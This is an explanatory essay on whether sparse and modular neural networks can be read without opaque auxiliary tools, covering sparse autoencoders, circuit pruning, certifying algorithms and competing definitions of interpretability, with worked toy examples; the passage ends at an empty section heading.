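# Whether sparse and modular neural networks can be read without opaque auxiliary tools

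## The claim that a sparse network explains itself

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts these numbers step by step until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers know the procedure and can print out every number, but they can usually learn very little from the numbers about why the network gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain those answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name mechanistic interpretability for the branch that studies a network's internal computations, not just its inputs and outputs.

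Most work in that branch builds tools to examine networks that have already been trained. A smaller line of work changes the training instead, so that the finished network has few connections or separable parts. The hope is that such a network can be understood from its own numbers, without those tools.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

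a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time. If a weight is exactly zero, the number it multiplies has no effect on that neuron, so there is effectively no connection between them. A weight-sparse network is trained so that most of its weights are exactly zero, whereas almost no weights in a dense network are.

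The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream, and one slot in it is a residual channel. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

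So the stream at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything that the layers have added since.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network scores the current position's query against the key of each position it can look back to, and converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then blends the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a set of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately.

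Researchers describe which parts of a network do what by drawing it as a graph of nodes and edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) draws this graph at the finest grain available. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes three nodes and two edges. Other researchers draw coarser graphs in which a whole attention head or MLP counts as one node, so a circuit they call "small" can contain many thousands of weights.

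A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges said to produce one behaviour of the network. The basic test of such a claim is ablation, in which the researcher fixes a node's activation at zero or at its average over a large body of text and checks whether the behaviour persists. Using the average is often less disruptive, because a node's activation may rarely be zero in ordinary use.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

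Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to read a network neuron by neuron, as a reader could if every neuron stood for one recognisable concept. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them.

Suppose a network has two units in which to record three concepts, A, B and C. It can share the units by assigning each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−½, √3/2) and C at (−½, −√3/2). To test for A, a later layer multiplies the two activations by A's coordinates and adds the results. The sum is 1 if only A is present and −½ if only B or only C is, so a threshold at zero distinguishes A from the other two. If all three concepts occur together, the activations cancel to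 zero and the information is lost, so the arrangement is useful only where concepts seldom coincide. Sharing is a bigger problem for someone trying to read the network, because the first unit is nonzero for each of the three concepts and so has no single meaning.

According to the superposition hypothesis, large networks do the same, using thousands of units to represent far more concepts along directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove the hypothesis, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. This matters because the case for sparse weights relies on superposition to explain why dense networks are hard to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopt the view that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled, sparse one, which suggests training a sparse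 network in the first place.

### Explaining one network with another

Researchers more commonly leave the dense network unchanged and interpret it with a post-hoc explainer, which is any method or model applied after training to a network that was not designed to be explained. The sparse autoencoder has become the standard example.

Suppose one layer of the target network produces a list h of 1,000 activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network in two halves. The encoder E turns h into a much longer list z, of 16,000 numbers, say, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the original 1,000 from it. In the usual textbook version, training minimises

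‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for more sparsity. After training, the autoencoder rewrites any h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and each is a direction in activation space. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, the features should be the concepts that the target had packed together.

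(The word "sparse" does double duty here. In a sparse autoencoder few *activations* are nonzero at any moment, while in a weight-sparse network few *connections* exist at all.)

The training objective does not refer to a human reader. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a dictionary nobody could understand would satisfy it just as well. A person or a language model has to assign meaning to each feature afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

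An obvious objection is that a sparse autoencoder is itself a neural network, with weights that nobody wrote by hand. It reconstructs the target network's activations imperfectly, and the error goes unexplained. Barez and colleagues list further problems. A general feature can fail to fire where it should because a more specific one has absorbed its role. For example, a feature for words starting with S may miss "short" because the autoencoder's dictionary of features also has a separate entry for that word. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce substantially different dictionaries, which is a problem if the dictionary is supposed to be an inventory of what the target contains. Accurate reconstruction also does not show that the autoencoder arrives at the activations in the way the target does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes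 such explanations good, finds that researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity, and it treats as an open question how to ensure that the features causally matter to the target's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the general worry with replacement models, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate parts of the original model with more readable components. Findings about the replacement explain the original only to the extent that the two compute alike.

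Defenders of these tools reply that a researcher can strengthen or suppress a feature, feed the altered activations back into the original network, and see whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. Šekrst and Geld accept that this test is partly independent of the substitute, because the original network produces the output, although the manipulated feature still belongs to the substitute. Describing these tools as "one opaque model in place of another" therefore seems too harsh where researchers have run such tests, but about right where they haven't.

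### From Rudin to the present claim

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the first full case against explainers. It concerned courts and hospitals, where a wrong score can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere, or in her words, "Explanations must be wrong." An explainer that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person relying on it cannot know for certain whether theirs is one of them.

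Rudin also argues that an explainer can mislead even when its outputs almost perfectly match the original model's, because the two can use different information. In the data on criminal reoffending that she discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race. An explainer that uses race can therefore reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't, and give the false impression that the model labels people dangerous because they are black. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in the American justice system, when it fitted a simple model to the scores and inferred from the fit that they depended on race. Anyone who suspects a fault then has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explainer.

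The first of these points is weaker than it sounds. An explanation can leave things out without being wrong, as a street map leaves out trees, and this does no harm if its users know what is missing. The second point is the one that carries over to neural networks, because the evidence given for a learned explainer is usually that its outputs match the network's.

Her remedy is to use models that are interpretable from the start, because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a male aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. These rules are the entire model, so no second model is needed to explain it.

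That works because the list is short and its terms ("age", "prior offences") had meanings before the model existed. A neuron in a language model has no such prior meaning, however few incoming connections it has. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every domain, and that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others.

The current argument extends her remedy to language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that build transparency into the network itself. The survey defines a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the network's computation, so that changing a component directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder attached from outside does not qualify, because the network it interprets runs just as well without it. Intrinsic designs aim for "structural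 fidelity", a direct correspondence between the explanation and the model's behaviour with no outside approximation. Of the survey's five design families, the two most relevant here are inducing sparsity, which includes weight-sparse training, and dividing the network into explicit modules.

Put as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. A learned explainer may misdescribe the network that it explains.
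2. The parts of a sparse or modular network are simple enough for a person to read directly.
3. So a sparse or modular network needs no explainer.

Few people contest the first premise in this modest form, and users of sparse autoencoders list the method's failures themselves. But the premise gives no reason to think that anything better is available, so the argument depends on the second premise. Being part of the computation does not establish that premise, since every weight in a dense network is part of the computation too. Structural fidelity guarantees that the reader is looking at the model itself, but not that the reader can understand it.

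The premise has a plausible mechanism. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, training has less room to spread one concept over many neurons or crowd many concepts into one, and a person has fewer connections to trace. Modularity is meant to let a reader study one group of units at a time, provided that little passes between groups, but the reader still has to work out what each group means. The most common modular design in language models, the mixture of experts, sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In the standard versions, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues, training tunes the routing for an even workload rather than for meaning.

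The same survey concedes that sparsity does not guarantee semantic clarity, and that post-hoc tools remain useful for stress-testing networks designed to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, with current designs making a network easier to analyse but not immediately understandable. Neither source reaches the conclusion in step 3.

### Three jobs for a reader

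The phrase "simple enough to read" also covers different kinds of work. For example, a reader might want to know how a language model correctly continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is".

Even a sparse network may contain millions of connections, and the reader has to find the few that affect, for example, whether it chooses a singular or plural verb. The reader could trace connections back from the output by hand, or use circuit pruning, a search that switches nodes off and keeps the smallest set that still gets the verb right. Circuit pruning is a tool of some kind, though it need not be a second network.

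The reader then has to label what they found. If a neuron is active on "keys", it might be responding to plural subjects, any plural noun, or words that end in s. All three labels fit this example and could fit thousands of others. According to Šekrst and Geld, the usual score for labels, which measures how well a label predicts when a unit is active, cannot distinguish what the unit does from something that merely correlates with it. Sparse connections may narrow the options, because the reader can see what feeds the neuron and where its output goes, but the reader still has to choose the label.

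Finally, the reader has to *check* the account. If the neuron tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, then setting it to its value for "key" should change the model's output from "are" to "is", both in the sentences used in the search and in new ones. Like the output of a separate explainer, an account of a circuit can differ from what the whole network computes, because the circuit leaves out most of the network. This can happen even when every node in the circuit is part of the model.

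A network could make one of these jobs easy and leave another as hard as before. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who built their weight-sparse transformers to be readable, treat the jobs separately. They use a pruning algorithm for the first and rely on researchers' own descriptions and interventions for the others. They also allow that the circuits behind complex behaviour in more capable models may be so large that understanding them requires automated interpretability, which would reintroduce an opaque tool for the second job.

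## What makes a tool auxiliary, and what makes it opaque

Whether a sparse network can be read without opaque tools depends on which tools count as opaque. If every computer program counts, the answer is no, because even opening the file of weights requires one. Counting only a second neural network would exclude a search that picks forty nodes out of several million, even though that search also needs scrutiny.

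An auxiliary tool is any procedure or model, other than the network itself, that a person uses to find, name or check the network's parts. The tool is opaque if a person cannot justify its output by following how the tool produced it. Justifying an output takes more than knowing what caused it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of giving reasons for decisions. If a computer rejects someone's credit card application, they want to know what justified the rejection, and they may not learn this from a list of the program's steps.

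Whether a tool is opaque can depend on the claim the reader bases on its output. Suppose a search returns forty nodes. Its log may justify the claim that these nodes keep the verb right on the thousand sentences tried, without supporting the claim that the network relies on them. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. The second use fits better here, because the search is the same program in both cases and only the reader's claim differs.

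### Building the network or reading it

Nobody can foresee the result of training a neural network. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, distinguish the training procedure from the trained network. People understand the procedure well, and students in a first machine learning course often write their own version of it. But people generally can't work out the rules by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs. If training counted as an auxiliary tool, every neural network would depend on an opaque tool, and there would be no point in asking about sparse networks in particular.

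So it matters when the tool is used. If a tool is used only to build a model, the reader doesn't need it to read the finished model. For example, a solver (a program that searches possible models for the best one by a stated criterion) can produce a short decision tree that people can read directly. But if someone uses the same solver to fit a tree to a neural network's answers, the tree is a post-hoc explainer, and Rudin's objections apply to it.

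By this standard, a sparse autoencoder attached from outside is auxiliary. The survey by Gao and colleagues also covers codebook features, a design that replaces the network's internal activations with sparse combinations of entries from a learned codebook. The codebook is part of the model, but its entries are unnamed, and whatever a reader uses to name them is an auxiliary tool.

### Selections and substitutes

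A tool for reading a network can return some of the network's own parts, as circuit pruning does, or a substitute for them, as a sparse autoencoder does. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction. It calls an insight endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it comes from a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. The paper treats this distinction as more important than whether the explanation is produced after training. For example, an algorithm can compare two neighbouring leaves of a decision tree and report what would have to change for a case to move from one to the other. Although the algorithm runs after training, its report is true of the tree because it reads the tree's own structure.

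Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) describes LIME, a widely used explainer, as fitting a simple linear model to a complex system's outputs for inputs close to the case in question. A doctor might get "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu, although the diagnostic system itself weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and produces no such list. Creel still thinks LIME gives a kind of transparency, because it can expose a strange correlation, such as toe injuries counting towards a prediction of myopia. But it doesn't show the steps by which the original system came to rely on the correlation.

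A selection is safer than a substitute in one respect, because it contains the network's own weights, but it can still mislead by what it leaves out.

### A short rule with an unforeseeable result

The philosophical debate about opaque computation largely starts from computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature prevents them from knowing all of these elements. Epistemically relevant elements are, roughly, those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys allows that these vary with the kind of process. Mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is part of its justification or too trivial to matter.

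Read strictly, this definition makes even simple tools opaque. A text search through a billion weights makes a billion comparisons, which would take a person more than thirty years to check at one per second, but everyone understands what the search does. Creel rejects speed as the criterion because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can understand it afterwards from the code and its logs.

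Duede and Davey take a more useful standard from the philosopher Tyler Burge. In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Their computer spent over a month verifying that 1,834 graphs could be coloured in this way. No human can check the whole proof by hand, but Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which graph the program was examining and how. The program was doing what they would have done themselves, only faster. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. By this standard the text search is transparent too.

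A mask search, which prunes a circuit by deciding whether to keep or drop each node, is a harder case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a simple pruning rule in eight lines. The program goes through the nodes in some order and drops each one if the remaining circuit still matches the network. A *learned* mask instead gives every node an adjustable number and tunes these numbers gradually, much as training tunes weights. Either way the rule is short and public. But whether a node is kept depends on what the search has done with the others, so in a large network nobody can foresee which nodes will survive, or go back over the run and find a reason for each choice.

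Creel's three forms of transparency help to identify what an opaque tool lacks. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Each can be present without the others. For instance, reading the code of a balloon-borne telescope will not reveal that cosmic rays have flipped bits in its electronics.

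A log of every step in a mask search does not explain *why* the surviving nodes work, although a researcher who publishes it with the code seems to have all three. Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that is learned, and that knowing the first does not mean knowing the second. Even someone who could trace every step might not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of the same difficulty, a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

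Hadad and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or": a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The output combines all six nodes with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the output is always x₂, and v₁ alone would reproduce it. The eight-line rule instead drops v₆ and keeps the other five nodes, whatever order it visits them in, because removing any one of the five makes the output wrong for some input. A reader who followed every step could correctly conclude that none of the five can be removed on its own, but would be wrong to conclude that the behaviour needs all five.

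### Checking an output without trusting its source

People often accept an answer they could not have found themselves, because they can check it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs designed to make their answers checkable. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, which is evidence that the answer is correct for the given input. A person or a simple checking program can then use the witness to confirm the answer without trusting the algorithm.

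Their opening example is the problem of deciding whether a set of points joined by lines can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted the answer. When the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, which the user can check line by line. When the answer is no, it also returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around the loop, so an odd number of lines would require the starting point to be both red and green.

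McConnell and colleagues stress that the checker must be simple and that the user must also find it easy to see why the witness proves the answer. The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or why such a loop exists whenever the colouring fails.

The "no" answer is more instructive for interpretability. It covers every possible colouring, including those the program never tried, and one odd loop is enough to prove it. A researcher can show that a circuit works on an input by running it, but the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters is more like the "no" answer and needs evidence about the parts the search left out.

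### Five hard cases

| Tool | When it acts | What it returns | Can a person check the output without trusting the tool? | Is it an opaque auxiliary tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that finds a small decision tree | Building | The model itself | Yes for the tree's predictions; its claim to be the best tree needs a certificate | No, because it is not auxiliary |
| Text search over a weight file | Reading | A selection | Yes, by looking up the entries or repeating the search with another program | No, because anyone can justify its output from its rule |
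| Sparse autoencoder | Reading | A substitute | Partly, by measuring its error and by altering features and watching the original network | Yes |
| Learned mask | Reading | A selection | Yes for the circuit's behaviour on the inputs tried; no for whether it is the only such circuit | Its rule is transparent, but its choice of nodes is opaque |
| Language model that proposes a label, which someone then tests | Reading | A substitute, in words | Only as far as the tests reach | Yes |

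The solver shows why we should first ask when a tool acts. Its search may be as hard to retrace as a learned mask's, but a reader of the finished tree relies only on the tree. They need to trust the solver only if they care that no smaller tree performs as well.

Anyone can measure a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, but a low error does not show that the network uses the autoencoder's features. A language model's label for a neuron, such as "plural subject", counts as a substitute because a reader who accepts it then reasons with those words instead of the neuron's weights. Nobody can even state the rule by which the language model produced the label.

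People can reasonably disagree about whether a learned mask is opaque, depending on whether they are satisfied with a published rule or want a reason for each node. It seems opaque to me for the claim at issue, because a reader of a circuit wants to know why it contains these nodes and not others. But a mask is much easier to check than a sparse autoencoder, since it adds nothing to the network it describes.

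### Whether an opaque suggestion does any harm

All science depends on instruments that few users fully understand. Humphreys mentions radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose outputs must pass through other instruments before a person can see them. Philosophers have long argued over whether users must understand the details of an instrument to know that its display represents something real. If astronomers may use such equipment, it seems unfair to forbid neural network researchers from using sparse autoencoders.

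Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, develops this objection using the distinction in philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how people arrive at an idea) and the context of justification (what supports it). According to Duede, opacity is a problem mainly when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and does no harm when the output only suggests where to look.

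One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between the geometric properties of certain knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs affected the network most, narrowed the geometry down to three quantities, and formed a conjecture from these. Specially constructed knots violated the conjecture, so the mathematicians refined it into a theorem, which they proved. The proof makes no use of the network, so the theorem is equally secure wherever the idea came from.

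As in the knot case, I think the source of a label or mask, whether a language model or a search, can stop mattering once the researcher has tested it on the network. This holds only if the test is sound, meaning that it never passes a false claim, and covers everything that the reader relies on. The knot case had an unusually good check, because a valid proof is sound and this one covers every knot to which the theorem applies.

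Duede and Davey show that what mathematicians can learn from an opaque model depends on whether its output can be checked. Suppose a language model writes a proof too long for any human to read. A transparent proof-checker can check each inference, and if the proof passes, mathematicians know the theorem even though the model is opaque. If the model outputs only the claim that it has a proof and cannot produce one, they have only its track record to go on. Duede and Davey leave open whether similar checkers are possible outside mathematics.

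Checks on circuits usually consist of trying a sample of inputs, and a sample can miss the inputs that matter. Hadad and colleagues report from their experiments on image networks that even infinitesimal changes to the input broke the match between the full network and circuits found by sampling. They propose a stronger standard. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output for an input z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output with all other nodes held at fixed values. The circuit passes if

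‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs

Here δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. To test the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check whether any input in the region makes the difference exceed δ. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only those close to examples that someone chose.

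Even a perfect test of the circuit's output can leave part of the reader's conclusion unchecked. In the toy network, v₂ and v₄ together also give x₂, which anyone can confirm for all four possible inputs. If a tool returned this pair, the pair would pass an exhaustive check even though it omits v₁, the one node that carries x₂ by itself. The check supports the claim that the pair reproduces the output, but not the claim that v₁ plays no part.

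The same gap matters more in an audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network uses a defendant's race. An opaque tool proposes labels for fifty neurons, none of them about race, and all fifty labels pass their tests. If the auditor concludes that the network ignores race, they are assuming that the tool missed nothing, which no test has checked. The justification for the conclusion therefore depends on the tool, even though it was first used for discovery.

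Opaque sources are therefore much safer for claims that something exists than for claims that nothing else does. Duede and Davey describe a system in which a language model wrote programs to construct cap sets, collections of points in which no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3. In eight dimensions, the system found a cap set with 512 points, which mathematicians verified. The previous record was 496. The result stands even if the system overlooked a larger set. To rule something out, an auditor has to account for the rest of the network by other means. Sparse weights offer some practical help with this. A plain text search can list every connection that enters the selected nodes from outside. In a weight-sparse network that list may be short enough to go through, whereas in a dense one it would include nearly every unit that could feed them.

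## What it means for a network to be legible

A network is legible in one sense if its list of connections is short enough to read through, but researchers use "legible", and its near-synonym "interpretable", in several other senses too. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that any such claim has to fix a definition first. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability still don't share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Gao and colleagues add in their survey that intrinsic interpretability has no widely accepted metric either, so most evaluations rely on proxies such as sparsity and modularity.

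### A network small enough to compute by hand

The definitions are easier to compare on a small case. Suppose a network decides how many millilitres of water to give a plant. Its four inputs are the dryness of the soil on a scale from 0 to 10 (x₁), the rain forecast in millimetres (x₂), the expected hours of sunshine (x₃) and the air pressure (x₄). Between the inputs and the output are two neurons, or hidden units. A dense version would have ten weights, but here five of them are zero, as are the constants b, which leaves

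h₁ = σ(2x₁ − 3x₂)

h₂ = σ(0.5x₃)

y = 10h₁ + 5h₂

where σ turns negative sums into zero. Take a day with a soil dryness of 8, 4 mm of rain, 6 hours of sunshine and an air pressure of 1,013 millibars. Then h₁ = σ(16 − 12) = 4 and h₂ = 3, so y = 40 + 15 = 55 ml. With 6 mm of rain, the sum inside h₁ would be −2, so h₁ would be zero and the plant would get only the 15 ml due to the sunshine. Air pressure has no nonzero weight, so a reader can see at once that it plays no part.

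### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton's strictest definition is *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. The watering network is simulatable because a prediction takes only five multiplications, two additions and two applications of σ. Lipton points out that a large model may still need little work per prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows only one path through them.

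He does not specify what counts as "reasonable", and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) confirms that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Some researchers have compared people's estimates of a model's output with the actual output, and others have counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

*Decomposability* requires every part of the network, including each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. In the watering network, h₁ is the water that the soil lacks and the rain won't supply, and h₂ is the extra water needed on a sunny day. The weights 2 and −3 mean that each millimetre of rain cancels one and a half points of dryness. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates decomposability with understanding a model module by module, so in a modular network the parts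 that need a meaning could be whole groups of units.

Lipton warns against trusting such readings too quickly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A single weight in a neural network means even less on its own. Doubling both weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it, from 10 to 5, would not change how much water the plant gets each day.

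Lipton's third definition, *algorithmic transparency*, is about the training procedure. For a linear model, people can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. The watering network can't meet this standard, since the doubled version fits any data equally well. Later authors use the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model uses to generate its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A dense network with published weights seems to qualify in that later sense, so people must mean something else when they call sparse networks unusually legible. Lipton's definition doesn't favour sparse networks either, because researchers train them with much the same heuristic methods as dense ones.

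### Compact circuits for chosen tasks

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI judge how interpretable a network is by the size of its circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that achieves a loss of 0.15 while every node outside it stays at its average activation. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, as is usual, 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. They then report the geometric mean of the number of edges in these circuits across the tasks. They treat a lower mean as a sign of a more interpretable network, but set no threshold for calling a network interpretable.

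A few very large circuits raise a geometric mean much less than an ordinary average. If nineteen tasks needed 10 edges each and the twentieth needed 10,000, the geometric mean would be about 14 and the ordinary average about 510.

The count also leaves out the edges that connect a circuit to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues draw a simplified circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges that determines whether the network closes one bracket or two. The six channels in their full account of this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out of the account contribute another 1,217.

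### A verified description for every weight

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines one weight at a time, without using chosen tasks. A weight passes the test if a short rule picks out the places in new text where the weight matters. After the weight is deleted, restoring it only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere must undo at most 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of all places. A network would be fully legible in this sense if all its nonzero weights passed.

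In the watering network, the rain weight could pass because deleting it changes the output only on days when rain is forecast and the soil isn't already soaked. But in a place with steady sunshine, the weight of 0.5 would fail, even though its meaning is plain. It matters about equally every day, so no rule that covers at most half the days could account for enough of its effect.

### A built-in interface for attribution

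Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out the definition used by the company Guide Labs. They call a model inherently interpretable with respect to particular questions about its output, such as which concepts contributed to it. A concept here is a variable that the model computes with, paired with a "semantic card" containing a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The model's score ℓ for a possible output token y has to split into separate contributions:

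ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part of the score that no concept accounts for. The definition has five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the contributions predict the effect of an intervention, such as changing a concept's variable. If they imply that the score will change by Δ′ and it actually changes by Δ, then |Δ − Δ′| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
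3. Validity: the model's training covered the altered states that such interventions produce.
4. Interpretation: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developers report the residual.

If h₁ and h₂ are the concepts in the watering network, their contributions on the first day are 40 and 15, with no residual. Setting h₁ to zero should reduce the output by 40, and it does. The change is also valid, because h₁ is zero on many ordinary days. It is harder to measure how much an input mattered, such as the rain forecast, x₂. Setting x₂ to zero represents a forecast of no rain, not a missing forecast. A valid answer would require training the network on days with the forecast missing.

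A model can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable that encodes "sports" along with hidden information about gender. The variable's contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing it, but the card "sports" omits the gender information.

Coverage is also easy to overestimate. Madsen and colleagues' measure of it counts both the known concepts, which come with labels, and the "unknown" concepts that the model develops by itself during training. If the known concepts contributed 2 units to a score, the unknown ones 7 and the residual 1, coverage would be 90%, but only 20% of the score would come from named concepts.

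The definition also covers little of the rest of the network. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the concept module sits between the main transformer and the output and has about 4% of the parameters. None of the five conditions requires sparse weights, so a network could meet them all while most of it remained as hard to read as any other network.

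### From five weights to 50,000

Suppose the watering network has 50,000 nonzero weights of the same kind, spread over several layers. At five seconds per multiplication, one prediction would take a person 250,000 seconds, or nearly nine eight-hour days. If only a quarter of the units were active, roughly the proportion Gao and colleagues enforce, the reader could skip the weights leading out of inactive units and finish in about 17 hours. A language model of this size would take much longer because it applies its weights at every token position.

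| Definition | Test | 5 weights | 50,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can compute the output by hand in reasonable time | Holds | Fails |
| Decomposability | Every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning | Holds | Holds by assumption, but reading one weight a minute takes over 800 hours |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton's sense) | People can prove that training reaches a unique solution | Fails | Fails |
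| Compact task circuits | A few edges are enough for each chosen task | Holds, with at most five edges | Can hold, if each task needs few of the weights |
| A description for every weight | A short rule predicts, on new data, when the weight matters | Holds for some weights | Can hold for some weights, at a cost that grows with their number |
| Attribution interface | The five conditions above | Holds for questions about hidden units | Can hold, however many weights feed the interface |

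Simulatability is the only definition of legibility that the larger network fails purely because of its size. The network can still meet the compact-circuit definition, which ignores most of its weights. If 20 tasks had circuits of 20 edges each, the circuits would include at most 400 of the network's 50,000 weights, or 0.8%. The network would score very well on this definition even though at least 49,600 weights remained unread.

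The network in the example remains decomposable only because the new weights are assumed to be like the old ones. In the small network, every weight connects directly to a measured quantity or to the amount of water. In a network with several layers, most weights connect one hidden unit to another, so a reader can't say what such a weight does until someone has worked out what both units mean.

### Readable parts, unreadable whole, and the reverse

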